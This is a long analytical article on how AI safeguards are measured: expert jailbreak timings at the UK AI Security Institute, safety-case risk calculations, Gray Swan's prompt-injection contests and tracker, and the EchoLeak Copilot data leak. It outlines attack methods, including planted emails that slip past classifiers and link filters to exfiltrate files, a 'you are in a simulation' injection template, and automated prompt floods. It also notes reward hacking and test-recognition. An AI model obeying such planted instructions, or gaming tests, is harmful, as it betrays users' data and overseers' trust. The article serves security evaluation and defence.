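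Account bans and monitoring could make a much larger difference, and the study had neither. In the human competition, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without MELON, and 0.4 per cent with it. Suppose that a provider noticed every attempt and closed an account after ten, and that attempts were independent. The attacker would succeed before the ban about 69 per cent of the time without MELON and 4 per cent with it. MELON counts as broken in the study, yet here it would force the attacker to go through about 25 accounts for each success. (These rates are only a rough guide. With PromptGuard in place, submissions succeeded more often than without it on five of six models, probably because different people made them.)

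The calculation depends on the provider noticing the attempts, and the search usually needed only a few dozen queries, too few to stand out. Someone planning a prompt injection can also rehearse on their own account or on a downloaded model, and send the victim only the version that works. Rehearsing on a downloaded model is less useful, because Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) note in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that such attacks often fail to transfer to the leading commercial models. Someone jailbreaking a hosted model has to make the final request through the provider's service, so bans and monitoring should work better against jailbreaks than against injections.

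The twelve also don't represent every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result refutes the claim that every defence fails against an adaptive attacker, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising dangerous advice.

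So the figures above 90 per cent don't estimate how often an attack on a commercial product would succeed. The criticism of the original evaluations still holds, because a low score against old attacks isn't evidence about new ones, and banning accounts doesn't change that. A developer who claims that a defence resists attack needs to show that capable people or programs tried hard to break it while knowing how it works. Even then, Nasr and colleagues write, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

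There is less evidence about products with their outer defences switched on. Kurakin and colleagues turned these off in their main tests, and their attacker only had to cause an irrelevant tool call, which might be harmless. In a smaller trial on AgentDojo, they left Google's outer defences running around Gemini 3.6 Flash, and an attacker limited to 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. This rate is much lower than in the 2025 tests, but the attacker also had far fewer queries.

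## Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute, and the safety case

The UK AI Security Institute attacks commercial models with their safeguards switched on, often before their public release, and records how long its experts take to get past those safeguards. The British government founded the institute in 2023, but it isn't a regulator. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that it can't approve or ban a model. It tests systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and gives the developers its findings so they can strengthen their safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million in 2026.

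### What the experts try to do

The institute also measures what models can do with their safeguards removed, and newspapers report the results of both kinds of test in hours. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to get through a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months preparing. The model had no safeguards and the network had no human defenders, so the five hours measure the model's skill at hacking. In a safeguard test, the hours measure how long human experts take to get a protected model to help them.

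The experts pose as attackers and change their approach as they go. The Indian Express describes four of them trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied.

The experts look for a universal jailbreak; one forbidden answer isn't enough to count as a full break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes such a jailbreak as one that reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. FAR.AI's judge, by contrast, didn't check whether the details in a reply were correct.

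In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and the attacker's effort would rise exponentially if each turn needed a separate jailbreak. This seems right only if a refusal ends the attack. If each turn gets past the safeguards 90 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 turns without a refusal is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. But an attacker who can go back and retry a refused turn, as Anthropic's automated attacker could against Fable 5, needs only about 111 attempts on average (100 / 0.9). So the argument depends heavily on account bans, or on something else that penalises the attacker for each refusal.

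The institute's attack success rates had stopped being informative. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reports that in May 2024, "relatively simple attacks" got four unnamed models to answer between 98 and 100 per cent of harmful questions. When every model scores close to 100, the scores can't show which one is harder to break. Measuring how long experts take to break each model makes that comparison possible, and a developer can also compare this time with how long an attacker would be willing to spend. The measure is imprecise, though, because what an expert can do in an hour depends on their skill, tools and knowledge of the safeguard.

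### Every system broken, some more slowly

By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. So none of those systems met even the weakest standard of security, which is that nobody knows of an attack that works. But this result doesn't measure how strong the safeguards were, since it would be the same if each jailbreak had taken a year to find. The published times are more informative about the safeguards' strength.

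| Model | Field | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | The attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Already public |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | New |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Within hours, for some | At least one in every round of testing before launch |

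The UK government announced the difference between the two unnamed models as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is a lot to rest on two numbers. Suppose that each time came from a single search, and that experts come across jailbreaks at a constant rate, so that the times follow an exponential distribution. For two equally secure models, the chance that one time is at least k times the other, in either direction, is

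2 / (1 + k)

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which gives a chance of about 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The improvement is probably real, then, but its size could be almost anything. (Experts who learn as they go would have less variable times, so the evidence is somewhat better than this calculation suggests.)

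The expert broke the earlier model using a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect what attackers had published by the time of each test.

Both times come from biology, one of the best-defended fields. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other fields, even on the same model, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It thinks the differences depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to protect. Because the institute doesn't name the models, a customer can't use these times to choose between them.

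The 2026 results are for named models, but they concern cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

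The security company Penligent summarises the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's system card. The institute found jailbreaks that let the model work for long stretches on finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and countered them before release. The institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

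The field, the model and probably the experts' methods all changed between the seven-hour and six-hour results, so the drop does not show a decline in security. The institute's results are also consistent with *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks and presumably tested after OpenAI's repairs, whereas the institute's experts could keep adjusting their attacks until one worked.

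OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. In a separate account of the launch, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain on those tests, but nobody can work out from a refusal rate how many hours an expert would need to find a new attack. It might take much longer on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, or about as long.

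### Paying the public to look

A developer can also offer money to anyone who breaks its safeguards, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. The title of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper on these classifiers mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming", which sounds far more demanding than seven hours with one of the institute's experts.

The institute's figure is the time until somebody succeeded, whereas a bounty's total adds up the hours of everyone who took part, including those who gave up. Suppose that 1,000 people each spend three hours on a safeguard that takes 40 hours of continuous work to break. The organiser can truthfully report 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but a single expert could still find one within a week. A large crowd does, however, bring ideas that a small team may lack, as Nasr and colleagues' competition showed.

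The rules for claiming a prize also matter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of one of Anthropic's bounty programmes. Participants didn't know in advance what information a correct answer should contain. Wrong answers carried no penalty, but participants could submit only once every five minutes, so that they couldn't win by guessing. The lack of a penalty made the task easier in one respect than a real attack, in which a criminal who acts on a wrong answer may lose weeks.

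Bounty hunters who are paid only for jailbreaks have a good reason to look for them, but may not have a good reason to hand them over if a criminal would pay more. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

A bounty also tests a safeguard against only the methods available at the time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

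### Turning hours into an argument

Whether seven hours is enough depends on who will attack and what they could do if they succeeded. Developers can set this out in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for a language model is that it isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently.

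The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, including those that deny dangerous people access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. It gathers evidence, such as results from red-teaming and automated attacks, and has outsiders produce or check some of it. Because new jailbreaks will appear, it plans regular retests. Finally, it explains in writing why the evidence and the retesting plan are sufficient, and shows this explanation to outsiders for criticism.

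Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at the institute, show how to infer risk from the evidence. They consider a novice attacker who has less than $30,000, wants to cause large-scale harm, and is prepared to spend more than two weeks on it. Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they fulfil against the time they have spent evading safeguards. Red-teamers who do something that would get a real user banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time it would take to obtain a new account to their recorded time.

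The extra risk from releasing the model is

U = a × D × (P_post - P_none)

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. P_none is the average chance of success without the model, and P_post is the average chance with the model and its safeguards. Both averages take account of how long different attackers will persist. To get P_post, the developer first estimates how far an attacker would get with an unguarded model, and then adds the time needed to evade the safeguards. If w weeks of work would take e extra weeks of evasion, then

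p_post(w + e) = p_pre(w)

where p_pre(w) is the chance of success after w weeks with an unguarded model, and p_post is the same chance with safeguards in place.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice attacker needs two days to find each jailbreak, and the developer notices and patches each one after a day of use. The attacker then gets one day of useful help in every three, so they make as much progress in twelve weeks with the guarded model as in four weeks with an unguarded one.

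| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with an unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 8 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 36 weeks | 2 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.028 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

(The guarded model gives the four-week attackers nothing because they get less than two weeks of useful work out of it, which Clymer and colleagues assume is too little to succeed.)

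If each success does £500 million of damage, releasing the model adds £271 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and £46 million with them. A developer that had set its threshold at £50 million could release the model with safeguards.

Most of that reduction comes from the patching. If the developer never noticed the jailbreak, the attacker would lose two days once and then have the unguarded model for months, so the extra damage would rise back to almost £271 million. A one-off delay of seven hours, the time the institute took, is trivial for a 12-week project. Even if a novice took ten times as long, the delay would be less than two working weeks. A safeguard that takes hours to break can greatly reduce this kind of risk only if the attacker has to keep breaking it, or if the difficulty deters people from trying.

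### When the developer has to act

A safety case has to stay true after release, when many more people can attack the model. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore keeps red-teaming the model and recalculates the risk as new jailbreaks appear. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The paper tests this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. The jailbreak speeds up attackers who have already started, but they still need time to finish. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. The paper calls the one-month deadline arbitrary, and it leaves little margin in the example above. A month without any protection could add as many as 0.045 expected successes (0.542 /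 12), nearly half of the 0.1 a year that the threshold allows. The true figure would be lower because most attackers would run out of time before the repair.

The argument works best for slow projects that need many requests, such as making a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues concede that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Hacking may increasingly be such a threat. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to get through the institute's simulated network. Real networks have defenders, so a real attack could take longer or fail, but a developer that took a month to respond to a jailbreak of such a model would probably be far too late.

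### Where the argument can fail

A developer can patch a jailbreak only after learning of it. In Clymer and colleagues' design, that happens when an output classifier catches the jailbreak, somebody posts it online or somebody claims the bounty. The developer would miss a jailbreak that gets past the classifier and stays private. This seems to me the most serious gap in using the example as a template, because a careful attacker would look for that kind of jailbreak.

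The red team may also be less effective than the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues require only that its members be better, on average, than individual novices. The institute's experts presumably meet that standard easily, and it is reasonable for a novice working alone, but novices can share what they find. If 5,000 hobbyists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 per cent (1 - 0.999^5000). Once that person publishes it, everyone else can copy it, much as the institute's expert used a public vulnerability to get the ten-minute result. The second model, which took seven hours to jailbreak, might also have taken only minutes if the jailbreak had already been on a forum.

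Red-teamers may also lack motivation. Employees who own shares in the developer may not want to delay a release, and contractors get bored. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for the risk they uncover, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and making sure none of them owns a stake in the company. Red-teamers also can't legally do some things, such as using stolen identities to open new accounts, so somebody has to guess how much those would help a criminal.

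The estimates of attackers are weaker still, because nobody knows how many people will attempt a given crime next year or how long they will persist. In the invented example, doubling the attempts from 20 to 40 would double the extra damage to £92 million and put the model well over the threshold, even though the safeguards would be the same. Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is reasonable, provided that nobody relies on a result that falls only just below the threshold. Writing the numbers down at least lets an outside reviewer see which of them the conclusion depends on.

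An outsider would also struggle to compare one company's safety case with another's. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to this even while submitting models for testing. A model that one institute breaks in seven hours might take another two days if their experts had different skills or counted different results as a break. (The article also credits the UK institute with 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, but those attempts were made in a Gray Swan competition, which the next section covers.)

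*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers report how easily people can get past their safeguards, how well the model performs once they have, and how often it blocks harmless requests. Developers would report these separately for each major way of offering the model, because safeguards may differ between platforms. For GPT-5.5, this would mean timing how long experts take to get past the final set of safeguards, which the institute wasn't able to verify.

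## Gray Swan's competitions: hijacking agents through the text they read

The UK institute's experts work in small teams, but it has also sponsored contests where anyone can win money by breaking a model. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the contests on a website called the Arena. Many published figures on prompt injection come from these contests or from tests Gray Swan has built using the winning attacks.

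### The 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that ran for a month from 8 March 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan set the models up as agents in 44 simulated jobs. Each job had its own tools and rules, and a forbidden act that participants tried to make the agent commit. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. A second agent sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and participants had to persuade it to charge $350.

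Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't single out one with a reputation for weakness. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a target. An automated judge ruled on each claimed break, and participants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes that oversaw the judging. Appeals probably raised the count of breaks, because participants would rarely contest a break the judge had wrongly accepted.

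The paper's abstract calls all 1.8 million attempts prompt injections, but participants typed many of them directly into the chat, which makes those attempts jailbreaks in the sense used here. Attacks planted in text the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for typed attacks.

The overall average was 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 divided by 1.8 million is 3.4 per cent. The figures probably differ because the paper counts breaks per session, and one session can contain several attempts. In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent. All three figures describe much the same events, apparently with different denominators.

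### Hijacks that the user doesn't notice

A later contest used planted text only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a marketing email. They had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. In most of the 41 scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of this out of the agent's final message to its user. A program checked the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored the final message.

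The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowers these figures a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the rule. For irreversible actions, the 16 per cent is arguably the better measure, because a user whose agent sends money to a thief has lost it even if the agent reports the transfer.

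Participants could also try an attack, read the agent's reply, and submit the attack for judging only if the reply looked promising. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of submissions.

### Turning winning attacks into a private test

Gray Swan can't run a contest every time a developer releases a model, so it stores winning attacks and replays them. After a stricter automated judge had removed doubtful attacks from the 2025 contest, Gray Swan took up to five successful ones for each pairing of model and job. The resulting set of 4,700 attacks is called the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART. Against 19 models, trying one attack per job succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of jobs, and trying ten attacks per job succeeded in nearly all of them for most models. These rates are far higher than in the contest because every attack in the set had already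 succeeded against at least one model.

The company keeps the stored attacks private so that developers can't train their models on them.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with ART and with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. OpenAI ran its own evaluation of GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. Customers therefore couldn't use the companies' safety documents to compare how well the three models resist prompt injection.

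How hard a test a set of saved attacks provides depends on which models the attacks first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and ran them against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the saved attacks had first succeeded against weaker models, so the set is an easy test for a strong one.

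Replaying saved attacks also favours models that were not in the competition, because none of the attacks were developed on them. About 67 of the saved attacks, or 2.5 per cent, worked on Opus 4.5, which took part. Participants had developed 44 of the saved attacks on Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again, so attacks developed on it accounted for a third or more of its failures.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

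On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public site that reports each model's results on 17 tests. Some, such as the test for reward hacking (cheating at a task to get a good score), have little to do with attackers. The prompt-injection test measures how often attackers hijack a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports that they succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, came last at 94.3 per cent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

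Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest of 13 models to hijack in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so Google has apparently improved a great deal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi comments on Google's own safety report and also calls the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class". The order of the top two models means very little, though, because Gray Swan would need roughly 45,000 tests of each, if every test were independent, to distinguish 2.3 per cent from 2.5 per cent at the usual level of confidence.

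Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds for chemical and biological misuse. The attacks include both single prompts and whole conversations. The table shows this rate for three models that Gray Swan added in November, along with the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

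| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 15 attempts (calculated) | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 15 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 19% | 2.9% | 36% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 29% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 59% | 6.2% | 62% |

GPT-6.2 Sol's chemical score for one attempt is 2.3 per cent, the same as Argon's prompt-injection score for 15 attempts. The calculated figures are rough, but iAfrica reports that the tracker showed these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. In the Cisco tests described earlier, the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 per cent for single prompts to 24.7 per cent for conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

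### What the attempt budget does to a ranking

The same calculation can run backwards. If attackers succeed with probability s within 15 independent attempts, the chance of success on each attempt is

p = 1 - (1 - s)^(1/15)

From p, it is easy to work out the success rate for any other number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt (calculated) | 15 attempts (reported) | 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
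| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.16% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.17% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.7% | 64.7% | 99.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 17% | 94.3% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, Nemotron is over 100 times as likely as Argon to be hijacked in one attempt, 41 times as likely within 15 attempts, and seven times as likely within 100. The models are the same in each case, so someone can make the gap look large or small by choosing the number of attempts.

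The number of attempts a security test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who plants a comment on a web page may get only one try at each agent that reads it, but may reach thousands of agents. At a success rate of 0.16 per cent, a page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 16 of them. An attacker who wants one particular company's files has fewer chances.

### Why the attempts aren't independent

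The per-attempt figures would be accurate only if every attack had the same chance of success in every scenario. If the scenarios differ but repeated attempts at the same one are independent, the true single-attempt rate is between 0.16 and 2.3 per cent for Argon, and between 17 and 94.3 per cent for Nemotron. The top of each range is the rate if attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others.

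The contest data show that some scenarios can be much easier to break than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have been broken at least once, but only 13 were. Some of the shortfall may be because participants concentrated on the scenarios that looked promising.

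Attacks can also be near-copies of one another. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation. These attacks succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Fifteen attacks from that template would tend to succeed or fail together, so they would amount to little more than one attempt. Attacks that each use a different trick are closer to independent, which may be why ten attacks from ART were enough to break nearly everything.

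Automated attack tools also tend to repeat the same attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities. They ran two attack tools against the same small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282, but the copy trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. At worst, new attacks succeeded against it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

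A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, though the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, because the tools' checks for variety measured wording rather than technique. A vendor's claim that its agent has faced thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it has faced many kinds.

Attackers succeed more often when they learn from their failures. When the same researchers trained agents on a more varied set of attacks, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time. But attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks the researchers had picked for being vulnerable.

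The Google experiment described earlier provides a rough check on the tracker's figure for Argon. In that experiment, Argon hijacked another copy of itself on 34 of 100 tasks, with up to 320 queries for each. If attempts were independent, the tracker's rate of 2.3 per cent within 15 attempts would rise to 39 per cent within 320. The two tests had different tasks, goals and attackers, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that a model with a 2.3 per cent rate within 15 attempts could still be hijacked on a third of tasks by a persistent and capable attacker.

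### The November contest

Gray Swan's most recent contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3 per cent of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4 per cent. At those rates, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed is about 4 per cent for Terra and 84 per cent for Nemotron. The 84 per cent is fairly close to Nemotron's 94.3 per cent in the tracker's prompt-injection test, even though the contest had live attackers and its own targets.

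Below this contest, the tracker lists totals of 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke anything. The totals cover 26 models, so they are neither the November results, which cover 24, nor the Arena's totals since its launch in September 2024, a period for which Gray Swan counts 147. Because they are undated, they don't measure the size of any particular contest.

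The same totals count every user message as an attempt. If the contest's rates are calculated the same way, a participant who breaks a model on the tenth message of a conversation adds one success and nine failures. Terra's 0.3 per cent rate would then understate how often a whole conversation succeeds. It also wouldn't be comparable with the tracker's single-attempt scores for chemical and biological misuse, where one attempt can be a conversation.

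### What the contests miss

When attacks are kept private, outsiders can't check whether a "break" was harmful or whether the automated judge made a mistake. Nick Winter, who works with AI laboratories on safety for Gray Swan, told Fakti that the field needs evidence people can verify and challenge, and a secret test set makes that difficult. Gray Swan has published the software for its indirect-injection contest and 95 attacks on Qwen that work on none of the closed models. It also gave the full data to the UK institute and to CAISI, and either could recheck a sample of the verdicts without releasing any attacks.

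Prizes affect which attacks people look for. Someone paid for each successful attack has good reason to find one template and reuse it everywhere, as one participant did with the simulation template, and little reason to spend a week on the most robust model. A criminal after one valuable target would spend the week on that target and would not need an attack that works elsewhere. A few skilled people also produce a large share of the successes, so a model's score can depend on whether they took part.

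Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026) that the pool of people able and willing to attack the best models has shrunk as agents have replaced chatbots (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models, but attacks on agents need more technical skill. A lower success rate could therefore partly reflect fewer capable attackers.

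The simulated jobs differ from real ones in ways that make attacks easier in some respects and harder in others. In the indirect-injection contest, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. A stranger planting text on a website wouldn't have this information. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters around their models, which made attacks easier than they would be against a product. Attacks were harder in that participants could plant only one text and couldn't follow it up after the agent had reacted.

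The realism of a scenario may affect how often attacks succeed, too. Attacks on coding agents, whose scenarios came from genuine transcripts, succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents with simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the genuine transcripts were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its scores.

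Different tools can give different results for the same model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor claims this is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5 per cent attack success rate contradicts that claim, unless PromptArmor made it before the tracker appeared. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to advertise attacks that others missed.

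### Who pays Gray Swan

Gray Swan has commercial ties to many of the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It also runs private contests for AI laboratories, in which the participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's largest contest, which ended in early November. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

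Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection despite the partnership, which gives this claim some support but doesn't rule out subtler effects. After the indirect-injection contest, each participating laboratory received the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. A developer can train on those attacks, and its next model will probably do better on a private set of similar attacks. That is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but it gives developers who work with Gray Swan an advantage in its ranking that may not hold against attackers who use other methods.

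Gray Swan also sells protection against attacks. On 2 December, the day after the launch, it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which the company apparently hardened itself. If so, it is grading its own product with a test it wrote, using attacks it keeps secret. An independent tester with different attacks could judge that version much better.

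## The Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak, and designs that limit what a deceived model can do

Gray Swan's contests take place in simulated companies, but in January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a planted email could make a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak its customers' files. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

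### One email past three protections

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot then follows the planted instructions and writes the most sensitive details in its context into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacts that address automatically while displaying the answer, which delivers the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

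Microsoft had three protections against this. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the researchers got the email past it by wording it as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule let the answer contact only approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on. They found a way past each protection separately, then combined the three in one email. An attacker with a Copilot subscription could presumably have practiced the attack in the same way.

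Aim reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft finished fixing it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming content, and it reportedly offers an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make planted text less likely to reach the model and harder to exploit, but the model could presumably still follow any that got through.

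Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. It could check this better than its customers could, because an employee would have seen only a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

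Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack in which a planted email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click the link for the attack to work, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Another such flaw, called ShadowLeak, became public in the summer of 2025 and affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer might have shown no trace of it.

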